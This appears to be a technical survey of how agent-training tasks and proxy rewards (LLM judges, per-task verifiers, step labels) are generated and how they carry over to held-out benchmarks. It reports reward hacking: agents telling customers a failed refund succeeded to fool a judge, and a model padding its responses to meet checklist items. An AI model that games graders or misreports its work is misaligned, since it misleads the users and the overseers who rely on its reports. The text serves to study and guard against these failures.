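An explore-first generator can only produce tasks about what its explorer finds. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much models discover in three text-based environments covering household chores, science experiments and crafting. They listed the places, objects and functions that a competent explorer should discover, let each model explore for 100 steps without a task, and counted the share it found. They then gave a summary of each exploration to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, before it attempted real tasks.

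| Explorer | Share discovered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Small models found less than a third of what was in the environment, and their summaries made the next agent perform slightly worse. The strongest model found nearly everything, so poor exploration is not inherent to language models.

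Ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks made both small models explore less. If the agent in training also explores to generate its next round of tasks, each round could therefore cover less of the environment. AgentEvolver and CuES avoid the problem by exploring with a separate model. Ye and colleagues instead rewarded discovery directly in one of every six training attempts. With this reward, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77.2% of tasks, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. Its success rate rose to 79.5% when it could explore before each task. The reward requires a list of things to discover, and the company could draw up part of that list from its own tool documentation.

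Agents also often fail to use what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In AppWorld, they added a command documented as returning the full solution to the current task. Agents saw this documentation in over 90% of runs and used the command in fewer than 7%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across a solution file in 79% to 81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

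These figures probably overstate how often agents miss useful information, because an agent might avoid such a file if using it looks like cheating. But that wouldn't easily explain why letting one model reason more raised its use of the file on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%, or why removing a file-editing tool roughly doubled use on another benchmark.

Narrow training seems to make the problem worse. On AppWorld, a model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks used the planted command in 3.7% of runs, against 6.3% when the same model was fine-tuned on a broader set of terminal tasks. The AppWorld-trained model solved more tasks at the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but fewer when given ten attempts (65.8% against 69.0%), which suggests that it had fewer approaches to try. An explorer with the same habit could open the company's policy file and ignore it, so the generator would produce no tasks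 that depend on the policy.

### Choosing the difficulty

Group-relative training requires a mix of successes and failures among the attempts at a task. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of getting that mix is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. This is 99% at $p = 0.5$, 83% at 0.8, 34% at 0.05 and 8% at 0.01. A training set full of nearly impossible tasks would therefore waste most of its attempts.

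The simplest control is to filter problems by how often the model solves them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, drops problems that the model solves more than 80% of the time and, in most stages, problems it never solves. Its reasoning stage repeats the check during training, so problems that were too hard are added once the model can solve them. It also removes problems that a stronger model never solves, since they may be broken. The stronger model has the same role as PAIRED's antagonist, which separates hard mazes from impossible ones.

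A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is too hard. An agent that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing all four of four attempts. For this reason, Chang and colleagues kept the unsolved problems in their coding stage, where they sampled only four attempts.

Filtering also changes which kinds of task the agent trains on. Removing easy tasks does little harm, because the coverage bound only requires the generator to cover tasks that the agent fails. Removing tasks that the agent never solves is riskier. If the company's agent fails every request that involves three tools, the filter removes all of them, and the agent gets no practice on the kind of request it handles worst.

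One answer is to make hard tasks easier instead of discarding them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, do this for agents that work in a computer terminal. They start from 100 existing tasks, called seeds, each with an instruction, data files, a reference solution, tests and a software environment. The current agent attempts each seed several times, which gives an estimated pass rate $\hat{p}$. The system then chooses one of three operations:

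- *Increase* adds constraints or edge cases, and the system assumes that this lowers the pass rate by 0.25.
- *Reduce* removes secondary parts of the task, with an assumed rise of 0.25.
- *Diversify* changes the data or the setting and is assumed to leave the pass rate unchanged.

Each operation can deepen the same skill or move to a neighbouring one, and the assumed shifts are about a third smaller in the second case. The system scores all six options by how close the predicted pass rate $\tilde{p}$ comes to one half:

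$$F = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde{p}-0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

A seed with a pass rate of 0.747 is a little too easy. Increasing its difficulty gives a predicted pass rate of 0.497, which scores almost 1. If the agent always or never solves a seed, the best available prediction is 0.75 or 0.25 respectively, which scores only 0.46. In the reported run, the chosen operations scored about 0.5 on average, so most seeds must have had pass rates close to 0 or 1, and a single operation probably left many of the new tasks too easy or too hard.

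A language model then rewrites all five parts of the seed together. The new task enters training only if its reference solution passes its tests, which shows that the parts fit together. This check does not measure difficulty, and Wu and colleagues state that the shifts of 0.25 are assumptions used for ranking.

One published case shows how much a rewrite can change a task. The seed task asked the agent to install a continuously running service, route and rotate its logs, and monitor its health. The agent never solved it. The reduced version asks the agent to analyze fixed log files, which keeps the reasoning about logs but drops the system administration. If real users need the service installed, the easier task prepares the agent for only part of the job.

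The other seed, with a pass rate of 0.533, required repairing several corrupted chess games and solving chess puzzles. *Diversify* should have kept the difficulty about the same, but the new task covers a single game with one illegal move, and its instruction states both that move and the correction. This may have happened because the generation prompt requires the instruction to mention everything the tests check. That rule prevents unfair hidden requirements, but it can also give away the answer.

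### Generating the environment as well

All these generators need an existing environment. Others also create the environment, either as a program or as a language model that simulates it.

*Agent World Model* (2026) takes the first approach. Its pipeline generated 1,000 environments, each with code that controls what happens and a database that stores the results. The agent acts in them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and tools. The pipeline also writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt, and a language-model judge uses this comparison to help score the attempt.

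DreamGym, the system in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), uses a language model to simulate the environment. After the agent chooses an action, the model generates what happens next, using a store of recorded and simulated interactions. DreamGym creates new tasks by making harder variations of old tasks whose rewards have high entropy, meaning the outcomes are hard to predict. For pass/fail rewards, entropy is highest at a success rate of one half, which is also the target in Envs-FORGE.

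*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes the trade-off between simulating an environment with code and with a language model. Code gives the same result every time and allows exact checks, but only works for environments that someone can specify as a program. A language model can also imitate a search engine or a live online service, but less consistently. Using a language model also weakens executability, because a simulated payments tool might accept a partial refund that the real tool would refuse.

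Generated environments can differ from the real one in their transition rule as well as their tasks. The company already has its tools, so it would gain little from a rough imitation of them. It could still use generated environments to give the agent general practice with databases and forms before training it in the company's own sandbox.

### Where knowledge of the target enters

Besides the sandbox, each system receives information that can bring the generated tasks closer to the test.

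| Source of knowledge | Example | Would the company have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment profile | Entities and operations prepared for AppWorld and BFCL | Yes, from its documentation |
| User preferences and difficulty | Three operations per task, "hard" | Only as a guess |
| Seed tasks | The 100 terminal tasks in Envs-FORGE | No |
| Recorded attempts | The small public datasets that DreamGym learns from | No |
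| Comparison with real tasks | Choosing CuES settings by distance from the originals | No |

It's reasonable to tell the task generator what customers are likely to want, as any sensible company would. But researchers who know a benchmark can predict its tasks much better than a company can predict what its future customers will ask for. Someone who knows AppWorld, for example, would ask for tasks with several operations. A fairer test would have someone who has never seen the benchmark write the profile and preferences from the tool documentation alone.

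The language model that writes the tasks may also have been trained on the benchmark, and could then accidentally reproduce test tasks. Chang and colleagues searched their 9 million fine-tuning examples for overlap with ten benchmarks and removed the 3,529 that contained at least half of about 20 eight-word phrases sampled from any one test item. Of these, 3,321 overlapped with Terminal-Bench 2.0, all from a single collection of synthetic terminal tasks.

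The search detects only shared wording, so it would miss a generated task that asks for the same thing in different words, or one that has the same solution but different names and dates. Chang and colleagues also checked the mathematics and knowledge benchmarks by comparing meanings and reading the closest matches themselves, and found 42 contaminated pairs that the phrase search had missed.

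## How success is scored without the true reward

Training needs a score for every attempt at a generated task. The task in the earlier example was "Cancel Dana Reed's Monday appointment and refund her deposit". In one attempt, the agent cancels the appointment, gets an error from the refund tool, and tells the customer that her money is on its way. That attempt should fail, and the main scoring methods use different evidence to detect the failure.

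| Proxy reward | What it observes | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone | The request and the record of the attempt | A convincing claim about something that didn't happen | A correct but unusual method |
| LLM judge with a reference solution | The same, plus recorded steps that complete the task | An attempt that matches a bad reference | A correct attempt by another route |
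| Verifier for each task | The database before and after | Damage that the program doesn't check for | A correct result in an unexpected form |
| LLM judge of an inferred final state | A state that a model reconstructs from the conversation and tool calls | A change that the model wrongly records | A change that the model misses |

Suppose an agent claims to have refunded a payment, but the refund failed with an error message. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score the attempt, could overlook the error and accept the claim. A reference solution would show the judge that it should check for a successful refund. A verifier, a program that returns pass or fail, would find the payment unchanged in the database. Environments with no real database to inspect need a different method. Developers can also reward a model for its confidence or for agreeing with itself, without a separate grader.

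### AgentEvolver's judge

Zhai and colleagues use Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model much larger than the agents they train, as their judge. The judge first looks for irrelevant, repeated or hallucinated steps, and gives zero to any attempt that contains one without clear justification. To decide whether each remaining attempt is correct, it checks that the attempt includes every essential step of the reference solution or a functional equivalent. Scores are continuous, with a high range for correct attempts and a low range for incorrect ones, and the score within each range depends on factors such as efficiency and errors along the way.

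To find out which parts mattered, Zhai and colleagues trained agents with simpler versions of the judge. A naive judge without the scoring principles barely improved the agent, even with the same kind of generated tasks. Adding the principles helped significantly, and adding reference solutions made the agent perform nearly as well as one trained on human-made data. This is good evidence that references make the training signal more useful, but the experiment measured the agent's benchmark performance, not how often the judge's verdicts were right.

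Group-relative training divides score differences by their standard deviation, so with a continuous scale it can discourage a slow success as strongly as a failure. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are correct, but six score 0.9 and two slower ones score 0.8. Their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, the same as for six passes and two failures. The zero rule could also rank a correct attempt below a wrong one. If the company's agent completes the refund and then lists the payments again to make sure, the judge might count that as a repeated step and score the attempt below an efficient failure.

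Reference solutions can also make the judge reject valid work. Suppose the agent can cancel an appointment from either the calendar or the customer's record, and the reference uses the calendar. If two of eight attempts use the customer's record and the judge doesn't recognise that this is equivalent, both get an advantage of −1.73 and the agent learns to avoid a method that works. The company might not notice until the calendar is unavailable.

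A wrong reference is worse than having none. The reference for the Dana Reed task includes a refund that the company's policy forbids. An agent that opens the policy file and politely declines the refund is right, but it has skipped an essential step of the reference. A judge without the reference might have noticed the policy in the record of the attempt and passed the agent.

### Rewards for individual steps

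One score for a 30-step attempt gives the agent little indication of which steps helped. AgentEvolver therefore adds a second reward from another model, Qwen-Max, which receives the task, all the steps and the overall score, and labels every step GOOD or BAD in a single pass. When the score is positive, a step is GOOD if it contributed to the solution and BAD if it was irrelevant, neutral or harmful. When the score is zero or negative, only steps that corrected or reduced an error are GOOD.

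GOOD becomes +1 and BAD becomes −1. The system standardises these values by subtracting a group mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and standardises the outcome scores separately. The reward at step $t$ of an attempt with $T$ steps, and the resulting advantage, are

$$\hat r_t = \alpha\, \hat r_t^{\text{attr}} + \mathbf{1}_{t=T}\, \hat r^{\text{out}}, \qquad A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \hat r_k$$

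where $\hat r_t^{\text{attr}}$ is the standardised label, $\hat r^{\text{out}}$ is the standardised outcome, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the labels. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{t=T}$ adds the outcome only at the last step. Each step's advantage is the sum of its own reward and all later ones.

Suppose a three-step attempt has the labels GOOD, BAD, GOOD. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1, the group mean 0, the standard deviation 0.5 and the standardised outcome 1.2.

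| Step | Label | Standardised label | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GOOD | +2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | BAD | −2 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | GOOD | +2 | 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4 | 1.4 |

Training makes the BAD step more likely, but by slightly less than the neighbouring steps. It would discourage a step in this attempt only if the labels from that step onwards included at least seven more BADs than GOODs. The labels therefore mostly adjust how much credit the steps of a successful attempt receive.

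Zhai and colleagues describe the standardisation in two inconsistent ways. In the method section, they average the labels within each attempt, then take the mean and standard deviation of those averages, so that long attempts don't dominate. In the implementation section, they describe normalising over individual steps. This second version would change the advantages in the example to 1.3, 1.2 and 1.3, because a set of +1s and −1s with mean 0 always has a standard deviation of 1.

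Under the first description, the labels' influence also varies from group to group. If every attempt has a similar share of GOOD steps, the standard deviation might be 0.1. With the mean still 0, each label would then be worth 1 point after weighting, almost as much as the whole outcome. The system ignores the labels only when their variance is close to zero.

Zhai and colleagues tested the two signals by removing each in turn. The figures below are pass rates on each benchmark's development set, averaged over eight attempts per task.

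| Reward used in training | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 3.1% | 29.8% | 17.8% | 41.8% |
| Outcome and step labels | 38.4% | 56.8% | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| Outcome only | 33.6% | 49.0% | 54.6% | 60.3% |
| Step labels only | 20.2% | 51.3% | 42.5% | 63.4% |

Using step labels and the outcome together worked best everywhere. In Zhai and colleagues' figures, step labels alone did worse than the outcome alone on AppWorld but 2 to 3 points better on BFCL, although they write that step labels alone did consistently worse.

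The comparison doesn't fully separate the signals, because the labelling prompt includes the outcome score. If the prompt still included that score when the outcome reward was removed, the labels would have carried much of the same information. A wrong outcome score can also corrupt the labels. If the judge passes the attempt with the failed refund, the labelling model receives a positive score and may mark the false reassurance to the customer as GOOD.

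With $\alpha$ raised to 0.30, the 14B model reached 45% on AppWorld after 20 training steps, compared with 28% for training on the outcome alone. But it finished at 43%, while outcome-only training finished at 55%. With $\alpha$ at 0.10 or 0.20, the final result was about 59%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the high setting made the agent overfit to the labelling model's habits. They could identify the best setting because they had AppWorld's official scores. The company, relying on its own grader, would have seen only the promising start.

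### Verifiers written for each task

When the environment has a database, developers can check what changed in it instead of relying on the agent's account of its work. The pipeline in *Agent World Model* writes a checking module for each task, which extracts the relevant differences between the database before and after the attempt. An LLM judge then uses these differences and the record of the attempt to classify the result as completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error.

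The argument for keeping a judge is that scoring with code alone works only if developers can specify success perfectly and observe it reliably in the database. In a generated environment, a tool may time out or make only part of an update. The code would then count the environment's fault as the agent's failure, while a judge could read the error message. Even hand-built benchmarks have needed corrections to their tests.

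Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air on these environments but dropped the judge. Their reward was 1 if the final state satisfied the task's verification code and 0 otherwise. To filter out faulty environments, they discarded any task that neither a strong model nor their own initial model ever passed. Together with the difficulty filter, this reduced 10,000 tasks to about 2,000. They also dropped a reward for following the original tool-calling format, in which the agent lists the tools and then calls one through a general-purpose command. That format doesn't apply to Rufus-Air, which has every tool's description in its prompt and calls tools by name.

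The filter removes verifiers that reject every attempt, and the difficulty filter removes most of those that accept every attempt. But a verifier that accepts some wrong attempts can pass both filters. For example, a program that only checks whether Dana Reed's payment has the status "refunded" would accept an attempt in which the agent also refunded every other customer. Chang and colleagues reasonably prefer a reward that the agent can't get by persuading a judge, but they don't report a comparison with the judge they removed.

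*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses judges to test verifiers before training starts. Its system, WildAWM, generates tasks on a simulated personal computer, each with a verifier that passes an attempt only if it meets every item on a checklist. Agents built from three open models make six attempts at each task, three of them with hints. An LLM judge, a second judge that can inspect the computer, and the verifier then score every attempt. If their verdicts differ on any attempt, the system sends the evidence back to the generator, which revises the verifier. The system also gives deliberately false feedback about outcomes to test how robust the judgments are. Training uses only the verifier as the reward, so the judges don't have to run on every attempt.

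Requiring unanimous verdicts on six attempts is a demanding test, but the verdicts aren't independent, because the LLM judge sees the verifier's results. Six attempts are also too few to reveal rare errors. If 5% of attempts would exploit a flaw in the verifier, there is a 74% chance that none of the six does. The test agents weren't trained against this verifier either, so they haven't been rewarded for finding its flaws.

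### Judging an inferred final state

Building a reliable simulated database takes a lot of work. AppWorld, for example, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, PayPal, 2026) replaces the database with a language model's estimate of what it would contain, called a proxy state.

Each of their 208 scenarios specifies the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the initial state of the account, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. One model plays the user and others play the tools. After each tool call, a state tracker estimates the current state from the entire history, because small errors could build up if it only updated its previous estimate. A tool call that should change something counts only if the tool's output reports success, so the failed refund would leave Dana Reed's payment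 as it was. At the end, an LLM judge compares the estimated state and the agent's messages with the scenario and decides whether the agent reached the goal. If it didn't, the judge also decides whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault.

Like a verifier, this method accepts any route to the right result. It also lets developers train an agent before the tools exist. But someone still has to write down the right result, and a scenario that lists a refund as the right result would reward the agent for breaking the policy. Three people checked 50 of the tracker's updates and, by majority vote, judged 92% of them correct. The company already has working databases, so it could read the state directly and avoid the tracker's errors.

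Chuang and colleagues report more than 90% agreement between their judges and people. Two experts labelled 50 conversations. They agreed with the judges 82.7% of the time on whether the agent reached the goal, the label that decides which attempts the agent learns from. Agreement was 94.7% on each of two labels for information made up by the simulated tools or user. The three figures average 90.7%, which may be the source of the "more than 90%" claim. The two higher figures mean little, because such errors occurred in only about 1% of conversations and a judge that never reported one would do just as well.

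Even the 82.7% agreement figure may be too high. Chuang and colleagues define it as the share of conversations on which both experts and the judge agreed, but no whole number of conversations out of 50 gives 82.7%. It matches 124 out of 150, which suggests an average over the three possible pairs of raters. In that case, all three agreed on only 37 of the 50 conversations, or 74%. Some of the disagreement could be between the two experts, which would suggest an ambiguous task rather than a bad judge.

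The choice of judge also affects the scores. With Gemini-2.5-Pro as judge and GPT-5 running the simulation, the completion rates of five agents were 5 to 12 points lower than in the default setup, but their ranking stayed the same. The agent trained on GPT-5's successful attempts beat its untrained version by 11.7 points under the default judge and by 18.1 under Gemini, so the improvement wasn't limited to the judge that had selected the training data. This was a mild test, though, because the agent only imitated attempts that the judge had passed and didn't search for new ways to pass, as an agent in reinforcement learning would.

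### A different reward for each query

The company's requests vary too much for one scoring method to suit them all. A program can check whether a refund has the right amount, but it can't easily check whether an apology is tactful. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5 chooses a reward for each query. It selects a scoring tool from a library or, if none is suitable, adds a new one. For open-ended tasks such as conversation, it searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a small reward model and wraps it as a tool. For mathematics and code, it writes a checking program. New tools must pass an automated check before entering the library.

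Feng and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and conversation. Training Qwen3-8B with any of three fixed reward models reduced its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32% to zero. GSM8K required the answer after a particular marker, while a second mathematics dataset required it in a box. The three resulting models put every answer in a box, and their reward models did not penalise this on GSM8K. Two of the three did better than RLAR on the second dataset, so they could still do mathematics. Training with RLAR raised the GSM8K score to 93.7%, close to the 95.3% achieved with rewards that people had designed for each type of task.

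A GPT-5 judge that scored every response directly reached 92.0% on GSM8K, and its average across all tests was only 1 to 2 points below RLAR's. But it used about five times as many tokens as RLAR, and the models trained with it wrote responses 43% to 48% longer than RLAR's. Feng and colleagues attribute the length to a bias in LLM judges.

RLAR needs a reference answer for each query, and GPT-5 supplied one where people hadn't written it. The experiments involved only text, so they don't show whether the method can score a long series of tool calls. In group-relative training, the tool chosen for a query must score every attempt at it, because scores from a program and a reward model would be on different scales.

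### Checking a judge against people

Suppose the company's staff grade 100 attempts. They accept 40 and reject 60. The judge passes 36 of the 40 good attempts and 12 of the 60 bad ones, so it agrees with the staff 84% of the time. It has a true-pass rate of 0.9 and a false-pass rate of 0.2. These two rates are more useful than the overall agreement, because they let the company correct the judge's pass rate:

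$$\text{true success rate} = \frac{\text{judge's pass rate} - \text{false-pass rate}}{\text{true-pass rate} - \text{false-pass rate}}$$

Here the judge passes 48% of attempts, and (0.48 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) gives the correct success rate of 40%. The rates themselves are uncertain, since 12 false passes out of 60 are compatible with a false-pass rate from about 12% to 32%.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a useful training signal either. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at easy tasks and 20% at hard ones, and the judge passes all the easy attempts and fails all the hard ones. The judge agrees with people 80% of the time, but the agent learns nothing from its scores in group-relative training, because all attempts at the same task get the same score. The staff should therefore grade several attempts at each task and check how often the judge scores a success above a failure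 on the same task.

These measurements describe the judge's accuracy on the current agent's attempts. Training then favours whatever the judge passes, including attempts it passes by mistake, and the earlier theory shows how a small average error can grow. Chang and colleagues saw this when they trained Rufus-Air to follow instructions. When they added about ten checklist items per task for desirable but optional content, the model learned to write long, repetitive responses to satisfy as many items as possible. With only the necessary items, its final responses became shorter. They also scheduled training so that the rewards most vulnerable to gaming mostly came late, which gave the model less time to exploit them.

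Suppose that after training, the company's judge passes 76% of attempts. With the original error rates, the corrected success rate is 80%, twice the rate before training. But if the agent has learned to write reassuring messages that raise the false-pass rate to 0.7, the same 76% means a true success rate of only 30%, which is worse than before training. The staff can't tell these cases apart from the judge's scores, but they can by reviewing 20 attempts that the judge has passed. They should find about 19 good ones in the first case and about 7 in the second.

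## Results of language-model agents on held-out benchmarks

Researchers can use a benchmark to stand in for the company's future customers. They train an agent on generated tasks with a proxy reward, then test it on the benchmark's own tasks with the official scoring. The test score estimates $J_{\text{target}}$, so the gain over the untrained model measures how much of the training carried over. The evidence is stronger when researchers also train an agent on the benchmark's own training tasks, because that run shows roughly how much improvement was available.

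### Generated tasks against the originals

Zhai and colleagues made this comparison with two open Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B (about 7 and 14 billion parameters). They trained each model on a benchmark's original tasks, on generated tasks and on a mixture of the two. In the mixture, they halved the weight of attempts at generated tasks. The scores below are average pass rates over eight attempts (avg@8).

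| Training tasks | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1.8% | 29.8% | 18.0% | 41.6% |
| Original | 16.1% | 58.8% | 46.1% | 68.6% |
| Generated | 23.2% | 49.0% | 44.3% | 60.3% |
| Mixed | 21.8% | 65.3% | 48.4% | 73.0% |

Training on generated tasks improved the agent a lot in all four columns, but it beat training on the originals in only one, the 7B model on AppWorld. In the other three, it gave between 66% and 94% of the gain from the original tasks. Training on a mixture of the two gave the best average for both models, at 43.6% and 60.7%, compared with 37.5% and 57.4% for the originals alone. This result suggests that the company should keep its generated tasks once real requests start to arrive.

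The smaller model's result on AppWorld may be due more to the reward than to the tasks. Before training, this model solved only 5.6% of the test tasks at least once in eight attempts. If the original training tasks were about as hard and their reward was pass/fail, all eight attempts would have failed on about 94% of them, leaving the agent nothing to learn from. The LLM judge used for generated tasks gives continuous scores, which can differ between two failed attempts. The 14B model solved 31.4% of the test tasks at least once, and training it on the original tasks worked slightly better.

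Researchers could separate the two explanations by training the 7B model on the original tasks with the LLM judge as the reward. If that agent also reached about 23%, the judge would explain the advantage. Researchers can't easily train on the generated tasks with the official scoring programs, because those programs don't cover generated tasks.

The 1.8-point difference between original and generated tasks for the 14B model on AppWorld is too small to interpret. With 168 test tasks and eight attempts at each, random variation between attempts gives each score a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The standard error of the difference is up to 1.9 points.

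Zhai and colleagues also varied the number of generated tasks. An agent trained on 100 tasks scored 40.3%, and increasing the number to 200 and then 500 raised the score by diminishing amounts. The 40.3% figure matches the 7B model's best@8 on AppWorld after training on generated tasks, so it is probably best@8 rather than an average pass rate. If so, 100 generated tasks did better than AppWorld's original training set, which is about the same size and gave a best@8 of 25.5%.

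The complete AgentEvolver system adds step labels and a store of written lessons from earlier attempts. The agent sees these lessons in half of its training attempts. Trained without any original tasks, the system averaged 45.2% with the 7B model and 57.6% with the 14B model. Both averages are higher than those of agents trained on the original tasks, but those agents didn't have these additions.

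The written lessons also helped the 14B model much less on AppWorld's official test set than on its development set. They raised the model's average pass rate from 51.5% to 64.7% on the development set, but only from 44.3% to 45.4% on the test set. The researchers may have tuned the method too closely to the development set, though the two experiments could also have differed in other ways. BFCL may not have had a separate development set, since several trained agents have identical scores in the paper's development and main results.

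### Transfer between environments

Each agent trained on generated tasks also took the other benchmark's test.

| Test | Model | Untrained | Trained in the other environment | Trained in the same environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 7B | 29.8% | 36.1% | 49.0% |
| BFCL | 14B | 41.6% | 56.0% | 60.3% |
| AppWorld | 7B | 1.8% | 1.2% | 23.2% |
| AppWorld | 14B | 18.0% | 22.9% | 44.3% |

Training the 14B model in BFCL raised its BFCL score by 18.7 points, and training it in AppWorld raised the score by 14.4 points, or 77% as much. Most of the gain therefore probably came from general habits, such as reading an error message before trying again. The remaining 4.3 points depended on training in the right environment. A large benchmark gain is weak evidence that a generator has produced the right tasks, unless researchers compare it with the gain from training on tasks from a different environment.

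Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Practice in BFCL gave the 14B model 19% of the AppWorld gain and the 7B model none. The 7B model's score fell from 1.8% to 1.2%, but that is a difference of about eight in 1,344 attempts, so BFCL practice probably didn't harm it. AppWorld agents have to write code and find the right functions among 457, and BFCL gives little practice at either.

### CuES and its untrained baseline

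Mai and colleagues trained the same 14B model on tasks from CuES and tested it on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on CuES tasks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 11.8% | 45.5% | 33.8 |
| WebShop | 25.7% | 63.6% | 37.8 |
| BFCL (base category) | 25.7% | 43.0% | 17.3 |

The largest gain was on WebShop, where CuES discarded about 80% or more of the candidate tasks. A low pass rate means generating more candidates for each task kept, but the kept tasks can still be useful.

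Mai and colleagues conclude that their generated data surpass the original datasets, but they compare their trained agent with untrained models, not with an agent trained on the original tasks. In the AgentEvolver comparison, training on the original tasks gave better results in three out of four cases.

The untrained scores are also puzzling. CuES and AgentEvolver come from the same laboratory and start from the same 14B model, but AgentEvolver reports untrained scores of 18.0% on AppWorld and 41.6% on BFCL. That BFCL score is 16 points higher than the untrained score in CuES, and almost as high as the score of the trained CuES agent. CuES uses only the base category of BFCL, but that should have made the test easier, because users supply all the necessary information there. Differences in prompts or in the format of tool calls could explain the gap. The gain within each paper is still informative,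 but the final scores of the two systems aren't comparable.

Comparisons with famous models have the same problem. On BFCL's base category, Mai and colleagues report 44.2% for their agent, 43.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 33.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, so the ranking probably reflects the models' setup more than their capability, and the agent's lead over GPT-5 is weak evidence of its ability.

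### Results that start from seed tasks or recorded attempts

Wu and colleagues started with more material than the company has. Their method, Envs-FORGE, rewrites each of 100 existing terminal tasks along with the tests that provide its reward. They compared it with three simpler methods, which also produced 100 verified tasks each. Few-shot prompting writes a close variation of an existing task, Self-Instruct invents a related task, and Evol-Instruct adds complexity or moves to a related skill. The agent was a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. The first two benchmarks below are versions of Terminal-Bench, and SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software.

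| Training tasks | tb-core | tb-2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| Few-shot | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

Choosing rewrites to suit the agent's current ability added 2.4 points on tb-core over the best fixed recipe, so most of the 9.2-point gain didn't require that choice. Envs-FORGE also improved three smaller models by 6.8 to 8.1 points on tb-core, which makes it unlikely that the overall gain was luck. But the comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the 100 original seeds, so it's impossible to tell how much the rewriting helped.

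*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* presents DreamGym, which trains agents inside a language model's simulation of the environment. The table compares DreamGym with training in the real environment, using GRPO for both. Each range covers three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, and WebArena consists of tasks on realistic websites.

| Training | Real steps during reinforcement learning | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
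|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 62–66% | 65–80% | 6–7% |
| Simulation only | 0 | 59–68% | 62–71% | 9–13% |
| Simulation, then real | 5,000 | 71–75% | 65–82% | 10–14% |

Agents trained only in simulation came close to the others on WebShop and were up to 9 points behind on ALFWorld. Saying they used zero real steps is a little misleading, because the simulator was trained on thousands of recorded real steps and the tasks were generated from a set of seed tasks. Training in simulation and then for 5,000 real steps beat training for 80,000 real steps alone in eight of nine comparisons. This fits the AgentEvolver result for mixed data. Both results suggest that proxy training works best as a supplement to some real experience.

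The text of the paper gives success rates above 30% on WebArena, but its results table gives 9.1% to 14.5% across both training algorithms. Nearly all the WebArena scores are multiples of 1/165, which suggests that the test had 165 tasks. If so, the simulation's advantage under GRPO was between 5 and 11 tasks.

Transfer in DreamGym again depended on how similar the training and test tasks were. Agents trained for WebShop did better on WebArena than agents that had learned by imitating recorded WebArena attempts, and agents trained for WebArena likewise did better on WebShop than agents that had imitated recorded WebShop attempts. Agents trained on either website benchmark did much worse on ALFWorld.

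### Training in invented environments

The agents in *Agent World Model* trained on 3,315 tasks in 526 environments generated by GPT-5, which also acted as judge. They were tested on the whole of BFCL, τ²-bench (customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company) and MCP-Universe (real online tools), and had not trained in any of these benchmarks' environments.

| Model | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
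|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9% → 64.5% | 15.8% → 22.6% | 6.2% → 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% → 65.9% | 26.4% → 33.5% | 6.7% → 11.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.3% → 70.2% | 36.7% → 39.0% | 8.4% → 12.3% |

All nine scores rose, but the BFCL gains came mostly from simple tasks. The 8B model improved by 26.7 points on the tasks that need the fewest tool calls and by 1.1 points on those that need the most. On BFCL's multi-turn part, the change ranged from −1.4 points for the 4B model to +4.9 for the 14B. AgentEvolver and CuES raised multi-turn scores by 17 to 19 points with tasks generated from BFCL's own environment. The comparison is rough because the starting models and test setups differ, but the company's harder requests would probably benefit most from practice with its own tools.

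Part of the training reward penalised any response without a correctly formatted tool call, including justified refusals. This is probably why the 8B model's score on BFCL's tests for unnecessary or invented tool calls fell from 76.4% to 70.8%.

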